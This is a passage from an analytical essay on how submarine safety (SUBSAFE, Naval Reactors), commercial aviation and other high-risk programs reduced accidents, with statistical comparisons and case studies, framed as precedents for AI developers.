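Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in May 1968, with 99 men aboard. As of 2023, according to NAVSEA, the Navy had never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified.

The 16 must include Thresher, which sank two months before SUBSAFE began and would otherwise belong to neither period. But the number is doubtful, because Leveson counts 15 losses and names them all, ending with Thresher. Adding Scorpion would make 16, so someone may have counted Scorpion twice, once in the total and once as the exception. Or the Navy may have included one more wartime accident. Cox warns that any total depends on whether it includes submarines that sank at a pier, ran aground in a war zone or returned to service after salvage. The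 difference between 15 and 16 hardly affects the comparison below.

Scorpion is harder to set aside. The Navy was in a hurry to get it back to sea in 1967, so the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer, allowed a shortened overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion never received the new emergency blow system that the Navy designed after Thresher. SUBSAFE itself had added to the pressure, because its higher standards had made some parts scarce. The cause of the sinking remains uncertain, but investigators listed a torpedo accident first among the possibilities, and Leveson considers an explosion in the torpedo room most likely. SUBSAFE does not cover torpedoes, so a certificate might not have saved the crew. But the case shows that in the program's fifth year an admiral under pressure could still send a submarine to sea without a certificate.

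The table compares losses in the 60 years after June 1963 with the number expected if earlier rates had continued. The second row uses the three commissioned submarines that the Naval History and Heritage Command counts as sunk by accident between the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1959 and Thresher. The third row covers only submarines that took on water without a collision, grounding or fire, which are the losses SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

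| Baseline | Losses before SUBSAFE | Expected in next 60 years | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses since 1915 | 16 in 48 years | 20 | 1 |
| All accidental losses since September 1945 | 3 in 17.6 years | 10 | 1 |
| Known flooding losses since 1915 | 5 in 48 years | 6 | 0 |

If losses had continued at random at the full historical rate, the chance of seeing one or none in 60 years would be about one in 23 million. The Navy's submarines clearly became safer, but this comparison can't show when or why. The rate of loss had already halved before SUBSAFE began, and the three postwar losses before the program are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the rate had stayed the same from 1945 to 2023, the chance that at least three of the four losses in that period would come before SUBSAFE would be about 4%.

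Even the 4% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Navy started SUBSAFE because of the loss of Thresher, so any baseline that ends in 1963 is bound to end with a disaster. Without Thresher, the chance of a split this lopsided rises to about 13%, which is not very surprising. Counting by calendar year also ignores how many submarines the Navy had and how long they spent at sea.

SUBSAFE's rules about pipes and valves cannot explain why American submarines stopped sinking in collisions, which caused many of the earlier losses. Going by Cox's descriptions of the 15 submarines on Leveson's list, six sank after collisions, one ran aground, one caught fire, two vanished for unknown reasons and five flooded (F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9 and Thresher). A fair estimate is that the program might have prevented about six losses in 60 years, not 20. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such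 losses would be about one in 500, which is still impressive. But Thresher is the only one of the five that sank after the war, so the Navy may have been getting better at preventing floods before SUBSAFE existed.

The fleet has also had serious accidents that do not count as losses. In 1969 USS Chopper, an older diesel submarine, lost electrical power and plunged until its bow was at 1,011 feet, though its test depth was 400 feet. The crew got it back to port, but the Navy retired it four days after the accident. In 1988 a fire killed three men on USS Bonefish, and the Navy did not repair the submarine.

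USS San Francisco provides more direct evidence for SUBSAFE than the count. In January 2005 it struck an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one man and injuring others. The collision wrecked the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow worked and the crew sailed home. The people who run the program regard this as a success because a 26-year-old ship met both SUBSAFE goals in a violent collision. One case can't establish how often a submarine would survive such a collision, but it shows that the parts inside the boundary worked when the crew needed them, unlike those on Thresher.

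### Complacency in the 1980s

In 1984, after 21 years without the loss of a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of the program. Auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and component failures made engineers doubt the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of experienced submarine specialists to investigate, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. They concluded that past success had made people unacceptably complacent and that people had begun to treat requirements as goals.

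Until then, the Navy had audited submarines but not the organizations that built and repaired them. Staff had also come to assume that a second audit would find nothing. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality assurance office in September 1985, and from 1986 it extended the audits to every level, including headquarters. It also concluded that the office checking compliance must have the same standing as the program managers and the technical authority.

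SUBSAFE had no independent safety office for its first 22 years, yet it lost no certified submarine in that time. Its early record must have come from something else, perhaps the redesigned equipment, the evidence rules and fresh memories of Thresher, with some luck. Admirers often describe the three separate offices as the program's cornerstone, but the independent office is better understood as a repair the Navy made when those earlier protections began to weaken.

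The count of lost submarines gave no sign of the decline. The Navy discovered it through audits and minor failures, before anyone died.

To keep the memory of Thresher alive, everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, attends training each year. They watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a retired rear admiral's briefing to nuclear safety officials, still listed ignorance, arrogance and complacency among the program's main challenges. In 2003, after years of cuts, Sullivan was not sure that NAVSEA would have enough engineers to oversee the work properly.

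### Bad metal with good papers

The reliability of signed evidence depends on the people who sign it and the tests behind it. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) describes three cases, only one involving dishonesty, in which unsuitable or untested metal got past the Navy's checks.

The first involved a 1987 military specification for pipe, which relied partly on a commercial standard and added further tests. Over the years, the body that wrote the commercial standard made some of the standard's tests optional and dropped others. Pipe distributors wrongly concluded that they could skip those tests for the Navy as well. The Navy's receiving inspectors misread the change in the same way, so they did not catch the mistake. Shipyards installed the pipe in critical places, and engineers later had to decide case by case whether it was acceptable.

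In another case, a supplier of a strong nickel-copper alloy stopped adding extra aluminum at the start of melting, since workers would cut off the weak end of the ingot anyway. Without the extra aluminum, more of the end was weak, but nobody retrained the worker who cut it off. Each test was genuine, but none of the samples came from the weak metal. The sample for chemical testing, for example, came from farther along the ingot, where the metal was good. The original manufacturer's ideal heat treatment also hid the weakness, which appeared only when makers of fasteners and other parts used the minimum treatment.

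The dishonest company was a distributor called Bristol Alloys, which altered genuine records to cover later orders of different sizes. Someone caught it by requesting the same record from both the distributor and the original mill and noticing that the two copies didn't match. The owner went to jail. The shipbuilder then inspected the metal and found many substitutions, some of which it had to replace.

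A longer fraud came to light at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, pleaded guilty in 2021 to falsifying the results of strength and toughness tests. According to the US Justice Department, she falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. She started in the year the Navy set up its independent safety office and continued through three decades of audits, until a colleague in the laboratory noticed altered records. Auditors can easily spot a missing test result, but a plausible false one is hard to detect without retesting the steel. The Navy had to spend money checking and monitoring the affected submarines. None sank, possibly because of the safety margins in their design, but the Navy had not meant those margins to substitute for tests.

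Welders can also ignore a procedure that the shipyard has approved. In September 2024 Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two yards that build American nuclear submarines, disclosed that some of its welders had knowingly broken its rules while working on submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy initially judged that the faulty welds on ships already in service did not affect their safety. In the worked example above, the sheet for such a weld could have carried every required number and signature. Inspectors can test a finished weld for cracks, but they cannot always tell whether the welder followed the steps in the right order. For that they depend on the welder's honesty or on a colleague willing to report the violation.

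## How did commercial aviation become about forty times safer?

No single office controls commercial aviation the way Naval Reactors controls the Navy's reactors. Airlines compete for passengers, Boeing and Airbus compete for the airlines' orders, and each country has its own regulator. The U.S. regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also runs air traffic control. Yet a passenger who boarded a flight between 2018 and 2022 was about 39 times less likely to die on it than one who boarded between 1968 and 1977.

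### One death in 13.7 million boardings

That comparison comes from Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, and his former student Jan Reig Torra. Arnold Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results by period.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
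| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell 39-fold over the 47.5 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. It therefore halved about every nine years, a decline of a little over 7% a year. The last period is only five years long, so its smaller improvement factor does not show that progress slowed.

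Death risk per boarding is the chance that a passenger who boards a randomly chosen scheduled flight dies on it. Barnett prefers it to deaths per mile, which he calls "a troubled statistic" in *Airline Safety* (2019). Most accidents happen near an airport, so an airline could halve its deaths per mile by flying twice as far on each trip without making its passengers any safer.

Counting deaths can also mislead. A Boeing 737 that hits a mountain kills 150 passengers if full and 50 if a third full, but as Barnett (2019) points out in *World Airline Safety*, the crash is equally bad news about safety either way. For this reason, *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) weighted each fatal accident by the proportion of passengers who died. If ten million flights include one crash that kills everyone aboard and another that kills 30%, the risk is 1.3 in ten million, or about one in 7.7 million.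 Over a decade, this method and a plain count of deaths per boarding should give similar results, because full and half-empty planes average out.

Deaths vary too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. MIT News reports that Barnett counted 12 deaths in 2017 and 473 in 2018. Longer averages show that deaths fell even as traffic grew. *Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, puts the average at about 680 passenger deaths a year in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and 137 in the five years to 2024.

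The improvement has been uneven across countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022 the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings in each of the first two groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, Brazil and India. In the third group, all other countries, the risk was 36.5 times as high as in the first, or about one in 2.2 million, which is roughly the world average of the late 1990s. The figure for the first two groups depends on very few events. One crash in China in 2022 caused 123 of the 153 deaths in those groups, and without it their risk would have been about one in 400 million.

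The count leaves out infections. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that Covid-19 spread on airliners led to about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022. The count also leaves out private flying, which is far more dangerous. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) reports 1,756 deaths in US commercial aviation from 1988 through 1997, against 8,046 in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026) reports that commercial air transport accounted for four of the European Union's 116 aviation deaths in 2025. Private pilots share airspace and regulators with the airlines, so having a regulator can't by itself explain the airlines' record, though private aircraft are also simpler and their pilots have less training.

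### What the airlines and regulators changed

Barnett suggests a combination of technology, training and the work of government agencies, but does not claim to know the cause. FlightGlobal, a trade publication, credited most of the gains to better technology and more reliable equipment. It said a final burst of improvement came in the 1990s, when safety managers began looking for risks before accidents happened.

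The evidence is probably strongest for terrain warnings. Crews used to fly sound aircraft into mountains or the ground because they didn't know where they were, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. A modern warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and sounds an alarm in time to climb. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits these systems, along with other technologies, with nearly eliminating such accidents among US passenger airlines. The link is more convincing than it would be if deaths had only declined in general, because the systems target the specific kind of accident that almost disappeared. Such accidents still happen elsewhere, including a turboprop crash that killed 48 people in the former Soviet region in 2025.

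Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Airlines train pilots to follow that instruction even if a controller contradicts it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller, and 71 people died.

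Safety equipment depends on training. Airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies too dangerous to practice in the air. Since the 1980s, after several crashes in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the problem, they have also taught junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. Most pilots and researchers believe this training saved lives, but airlines introduced it alongside better aircraft and warnings, so nobody can separate its effect on the accident rate from theirs.

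A regulator must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before any airline can fly it. The manufacturer shows through analysis and tests that the design meets written standards. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators accept this kind of probability estimate, which SUBSAFE does not use. Better designs clearly helped, but an estimate this small is only as reliable as the engineers' assumptions about how parts fail and how pilots respond.

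When a crash happens, independent investigators work out what went wrong. In the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither regulates airlines nor runs air traffic control. The board doesn't assign blame, and its *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025) explains that the law bars people from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board can recommend changes, but it can't order the FAA to make them.

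International comparisons give mixed support for the value of these reports. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that governments had completed 63% of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate (19%) and the highest accident rate, but the former Soviet region had the highest completion rate (81%) and an accident rate well above the world average.

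Airlines now have too few crashes to learn much from them alone, so they also collect information about smaller mistakes. In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up programs in which pilots, mechanics and others can report their own errors without punishment, unless they acted recklessly or broke rules on purpose. In 2017, for example, an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported themselves. They explained that they could see only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Investigators might have taken longer to learn this if they had started by threatening the crew's licenses.

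Reports include only what people notice and choose to tell, so airlines also download data from routine flights. By 2018, operators responsible for 99% of US airline operations were sending information to the FAA's shared database, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Analysts used it to discover that terrain warnings often went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust them. The industry changed the procedures and equipment, and reports of false alarms fell. Such data can reveal that a safeguard is weakening before anyone dies, though it can't show how many deaths these changes prevented.

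### A bar set in advance

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, recalls in his history of CAST for the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) that many observers thought the goal was "utterly beyond reach".

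CAST is therefore a closer precedent than either Navy program for an AI developer facing the adequacy bar. A commission announced a standard, skeptics said nobody could meet it, and ten years later people could check whether anyone had. CAST also partly avoids the selection problem that Roberts describes, because the commission set its target before anyone knew the result.

CAST worked through one type of accident at a time:

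1. An analysis team reconstructed past accidents event by event. The first team studied ten cases of controlled flight into terrain.
2. The team identified each problem, including some that official investigators hadn't explicitly noted, and proposed ways to prevent it. The first team came up with 106 measures. A later team, studying loss of control in flight, came up with 292.
3. The team scored each measure for how well it would prevent that type of accident.
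4. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, free of long regulatory delays and acceptable to the public.
5. That team combined the best measures into a few projects, and specified who would do what, by when and at what cost.
6. A permanent data group estimated how much each project would reduce the overall risk, so that CAST could choose among them.

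Participation was voluntary, but executive committee members had the authority to commit their organizations, and everyone expected them to keep their promises. By October 2007, CAST had developed 65 projects and finished 40. It estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

Estimates differ on whether CAST met its goal. Matthews reports a 73% reduction in risk, just short of the goal. This is mainly CAST's own estimate of what its projects achieved, based on how far each would have reduced the risk of past accidents. The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, which would beat the goal, but it attributes the drop to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

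These figures measure fatality risk, which gives more weight to crashes that kill more people. That differs slightly from the goal the FAA announced in 1998, which was to reduce fatal accidents per million flight hours, a measure that counts a crash with one death the same as a crash with 200. In June 2000, GAO found that the FAA and the Department of Transportation still had not agreed on how to measure progress toward the target the commission had already set.

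Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The worldwide trend, a decline of 7% a year, would have left the US risk at 48% of its starting level after ten years. It fell to 17%, about a third of that. The difference is a rough guide to what CAST might have added. It could be too high, because some of the improvement may be luck or recovery from the unusually bad years that prompted the goal. But China and several Latin American countries adopted CAST's measures, so the worldwide trend may include some of its success, which would make the estimate too low.

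Accidents were also too rare for one year's count to settle the question. GAO expected nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007 if the rate did not improve. Cutting the rate by 80% would reduce the average to 1.8, with no fatal accidents in about one year in six and four or more in about one in nine. Halving the rate would still have left about one year in six with two or fewer fatal accidents. CAST probably deserves a substantial part of the credit for the fall, but no one has shown how much.

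The organizers were less ambitious about private flying. They rejected the 80% goal and aimed for 350 fatal accidents in 2007, about 20% below the number they projected. Because they chose their own targets, they were able to set an interim goal of 379 a year for the years before that, even though there had been only 354 in 1999.

### Rivals under common rules

CAST's members included Boeing and Airbus, the airlines, pilots' and controllers' unions, NASA, the Department of Defense and the FAA. None of them commanded the rest. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. Airlines had a selfish reason to cooperate, since a crash at one airline may make passengers afraid to fly on any airline.

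Cooperation was voluntary, but airlines also had to follow binding rules. An airline needs the FAA's permission to operate, and the FAA can revoke it. Since March 2018 every scheduled US airline has also needed a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assessing them and checking whether the remedies work. The airline must name an executive accountable for safety.

Airlines that submit to common standards also have better records outside the United States. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for others. The audit may help, but richer and better-run airlines are also more likely to seek it.

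The aviation industry spread its safety discoveries to as many competitors as possible, which is almost the opposite of the secrecy Yudkowsky asks of AI projects. It could also learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people but did not end the industry, an opportunity AI developers may not have.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, less than three months after the FAA published its account of two decades of success, a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

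The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. Boeing had increased the software's power during development and assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within seconds, but it left MCAS out of their manuals.

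The FAA had certified the design, but it does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The Boeing employees who did this work lacked the independence of a technical authority, because they sometimes had to refuse something their own company wanted while it was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus.

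After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, regulators in China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did. It helped that no single authority was in charge, because other regulators could act while the FAA hesitated. The FAA then kept the plane grounded for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

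Neither crash appears in US airline statistics, because neither airline was American. Barnett puts Indonesia and Ethiopia in his third group, the countries with the worst records. Sorting deaths by the airline's country would therefore add the deaths from both crashes to that group's total, even though an American company designed the plane and an American agency approved it.

Boeing had problems in manufacturing as well as design. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the job. SUBSAFE's re-entry control procedure is meant to prevent this kind of unrecorded work.

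### The toll in 2025

IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people aboard died, about twice the five-year average of 198. Two crashes caused 77% of the deaths. An Air India crash killed 241 people aboard, and the midair collision at Washington killed 64 on the airliner.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, uses different definitions from IATA's and got different results. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026), ICAO counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, down from ten fatal accidents the year before. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight, and both organizations counted more deaths than the year before.

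Airlines carried nearly five billion passengers in 2025, with roughly one death on board for every 13 million passengers, about the same as Barnett's average for 2018–2022. Although 2025 was a bad year, it was still far safer than an ordinary year in the 1990s. IATA's five-year averages also suggest that progress may be slowing. The rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, and at that pace it would take about 13 years to halve.

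No full count exists yet for 2026. Travel Radar's *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (2026), an unofficial tally by a news site, had counted only one fatal accident on a commercial aircraft by June 17.

### 15,214 close encounters

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

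The helicopter was following Route 4, an FAA route along the east bank of the Potomac River where helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. A jet descending normally toward runway 33 would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter at that height, and this helicopter was at about 278 feet. The controller, who was handling both helicopters and airplanes, asked the helicopter's crew if they could see the jet. They said yes and offered to keep clear of it by eye, but they had probably mistaken another aircraft for it or never found it. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the message.

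The danger was already on record. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That was about one for every 62 airline takeoffs and landings. In 85 of those cases, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Those 39 months without a collision did not prove that the arrangement was safe. The calculation used earlier for naval reactors shows that 15,214 encounters without a collision rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about one in 5,000 per encounter. At about 390 encounters a month, a risk just below that limit would still mean a collision roughly every 13 months.

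Several organizations had part of the evidence. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress a detailed account in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*:

- The FAA's air traffic branch had software that flagged risky encounters. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none as a near midair collision.
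- ASIAS, the shared database that had found the false terrain warnings, had access to data on how close aircraft came, but its analysts did not actively monitor it.
- PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had the required safety management system but could not see those data.
- The Army did not take part in ASIAS or routinely analyze data from its helicopters' flights, so it did not know how often they flew too high.

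Controllers had also tried to fix the problem. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not act, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group later asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because its specifications reserved the term "hotspots" for hazards on the ground. The agency was also supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but could not produce any record that it had.

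The controller received an automatic alert shortly before the collision. Homendy cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the accident, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. Naval Reactors limits alarms to avoid this problem. The jet's collision avoidance system gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. It could not issue an instruction to climb because its designers had disabled such instructions below 900 feet to prevent false alarms.

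The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames failures of airspace design, oversight and risk management at the FAA and the Army. Homendy also describes air traffic staff who feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, some of whom would speak to investigators only when they had retired or were about to. The FAA had promoted open reporting among airlines for two decades but did not consistently practice it in its own air traffic branch. The FAA also both designs routes and oversees their safety, and its internal oversight office did not make it close the route where the collision happened.

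The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require equipment called ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and displays them to the pilot. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. After the collision, the NTSB's simulations showed that the equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal on the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In equipment on both civilian and military aircraft in busy airspace. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. Congress had not yet voted on the deal.

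## Was it the organization that made them safe?

These institutions are precedents for AI developers only if they became safe by changing how they worked. But better technology, more money or luck could also explain their records, and researchers tend to study only the successes. To separate the explanations, a historian needs to compare these institutions with an organization that ran similar machines differently.

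Airlines offer a rough comparison. Carriers worldwide fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found far higher death risks in some countries than in others, so modern aircraft can't fully explain airline safety. But poorer countries also tend to have older planes, worse-equipped airports and less money for inspectors, so the gap doesn't show how much safety depends on organization. Military and space programs allow closer comparisons.

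### Two nuclear navies

The Soviet Union built more nuclear ships than all other countries combined, and most of them used pressurized-water reactors, as American ships do. On July 4, 1961, a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its cooling. Eight sailors died of radiation exposure they received while repairing the pipes to prevent a meltdown, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005).

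In *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (1996), Povl Ølgaard of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory tried to count all such accidents. He started with 61 reported events and discarded 20, mostly because the reports gave too little detail, were not credible or were duplicates. He also estimated reactor-years up to 1994.

| | Soviet Union and Russia | United States, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 7,700 | 4,100 |
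| Reactor accidents | 16 | 0 |
| Severe accidents of any kind | 20 | 3 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference in reactor accidents. If both groups had faced the same risk per reactor-year, the chance of all 16 accidents happening on Soviet ships would have been (7,700/11,800)^16, or about one in 900.

Technology explains more. Four of the 16 accidents involved reactors cooled by liquid metal, which can solidify in the pipes if it gets too cold. Without those four, the chance rises to about one in 170. Another four happened on first-generation submarines and one on the first nuclear icebreaker, Lenin. Early Soviet ships probably had weak emergency cooling, and some of Ølgaard's sources claim they had none.

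But organizations choose their technology. Rickover gave up liquid metal after trying it in Seawolf. The Soviet Navy built a whole class of fast, deep-diving submarines, the Alfas, around it. They gave so much trouble that by 1990 the navy had retired all but one, according to *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press). The same article attributes the American record to more open communication, more widely shared power, officials who dealt with several outside groups, and Rickover himself. According to the article, the Soviet Navy took risks with radical designs because it was behind and wanted to catch up, a reason that has little to do with bad management.

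The best evidence about working practices comes from five Soviet accidents in which a chain reaction ran out of control while the reactor was shut down. Workers were refueling the reactor, working on its control rods or carrying out a test. Ølgaard blames human error and a lack of working instruments. American reactors have the same hazard, because a cold pressurized-water reactor can start up violently if someone removes all its control rods. But five accidents are too few to prove much by themselves, because if the risk were equal on both sides, all five would be Soviet about 12% of the time.

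Secrecy is harder to rule out. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. His list of Soviet accidents agreed well with the damaged reactors that the Soviet Navy had dumped at sea or left in port, but he had no such check for American ships. He also didn't count as a reactor accident a small coolant leak that an American submarine's crew repaired at sea.

The last row of the table may be the most revealing. The Soviet rate of severe accidents of every kind was only three to four times the Western rate, and two of the three Western accidents were the losses of Thresher and Scorpion. The US Navy's advantage was therefore greatest in reactors, the one area that Rickover's office controlled. Thresher's reactor and its brazed pipe joints belonged to the same rich navy, but only the reactor had an office like Rickover's overseeing it. This favors organization over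 national wealth as the explanation, although reactors and pipe joints also present different engineering problems.

Money still matters to safety. Ølgaard repeats a Western press report that a power company near Murmansk cut off electricity to a naval base that had not paid its bill. A submarine recently back from patrol needed the power to cool its reactor, and soldiers forced the company's staff at gunpoint to restore it.

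The British and French navies had too few reactor-years to show whether a navy organized differently from Rickover's can do as well. They had only about 500 between them, and even at the Soviet accident rate, they would have had a 35% chance of no accidents.

### An Army reactor in Idaho

On January 3, 1961, a small Army power reactor called SL-1 exploded and killed the three servicemen working on it. SL-1 was at the same government test station in Idaho as S1W, Rickover's first prototype. Both reactors used water as coolant, and the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both, so neither national wealth nor access to American science can explain the difference in their records.

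The crew was reassembling the machinery that moved the control rods. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of its investigation board, concludes that the likeliest cause was a sudden movement of the central rod by more than about 20 inches. The investigators thought this could hardly have happened by accident unless the rod had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it. They never established what happened, but they found plenty wrong with how people ran the reactor:

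- Control rods had stuck many times, and strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons, had bowed and lost material. After studying the loss of boron, reviewers recommended ending a routine inspection of the fuel and continuing to run the reactor.
- Nobody outside the operating organization routinely audited its work.
- The crew knew the routine tasks but lacked the usual operators' grounding in reactor physics. Their instructions for reassembly listed the steps without a clear warning about lifting a rod too far.
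- Nobody was in the control room watching the instruments during the work.
- The contractor, the Commission's Idaho office and several offices at its headquarters all shared responsibility for safety.

Naval Reactors differed on almost all these points, from its training in theory to its single line of responsibility.

SL-1 also had a dangerous design, because moving a single rod could start a chain reaction. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), the Commission announced that future designs would not allow this. It also ordered operators of low-power test reactors to write detailed procedures. Two-page documents grew into thick books, and some reactors at the site stayed shut for two years. Because the Commission changed designs and procedures together, a better record afterward could not show which change mattered more.

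SL-1 also has the opposite selection problem from the successes. People remember it because it failed, while other Army reactors, in Greenland and elsewhere, performed well. The accident shows how an organization can let known defects accumulate, but not how often this ends in disaster.

### The Navy and NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with both Navy programs after the second of two space shuttle accidents that each killed seven people. In January 1986 cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets. Hot gas leaked through, and the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after liftoff. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch.

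Chapter 7 of the board's report contrasts the organizations on these points, among others:

- Who owns the requirements: In the Navy programs, a technical authority does. NASA gave the Shuttle Program control over cost, schedule, safety, requirements and waivers.
- How easily people can waive them: SUBSAFE grants few waivers. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them, or 77%, had waivers. Nobody had reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.
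- Who pays the safety staff: Shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's centers, so they decided how much checking to pay for. SUBSAFE is relatively immune to budget pressure.
- What happens to dissent: Managers at Naval Reactors must look for objections when nobody offers any. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it.

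In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleague Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how a NASA safety panel lost its independence. NASA set up the panel in 1981 to review shuttle hazards, and its members and chair came from the safety organizations. The Shuttle Program first asked to send advisers, then members. By 2000 the panel had more program representatives than safety engineers, and a program representative chaired it. The panel still existed, so an outsider would not have seen the change from a list of NASA's committees.

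The board also faults NASA for failing to teach new engineers and future managers about its past accidents. Naval Reactors, which ran a seminar on Challenger, was teaching that accident more systematically than NASA was.

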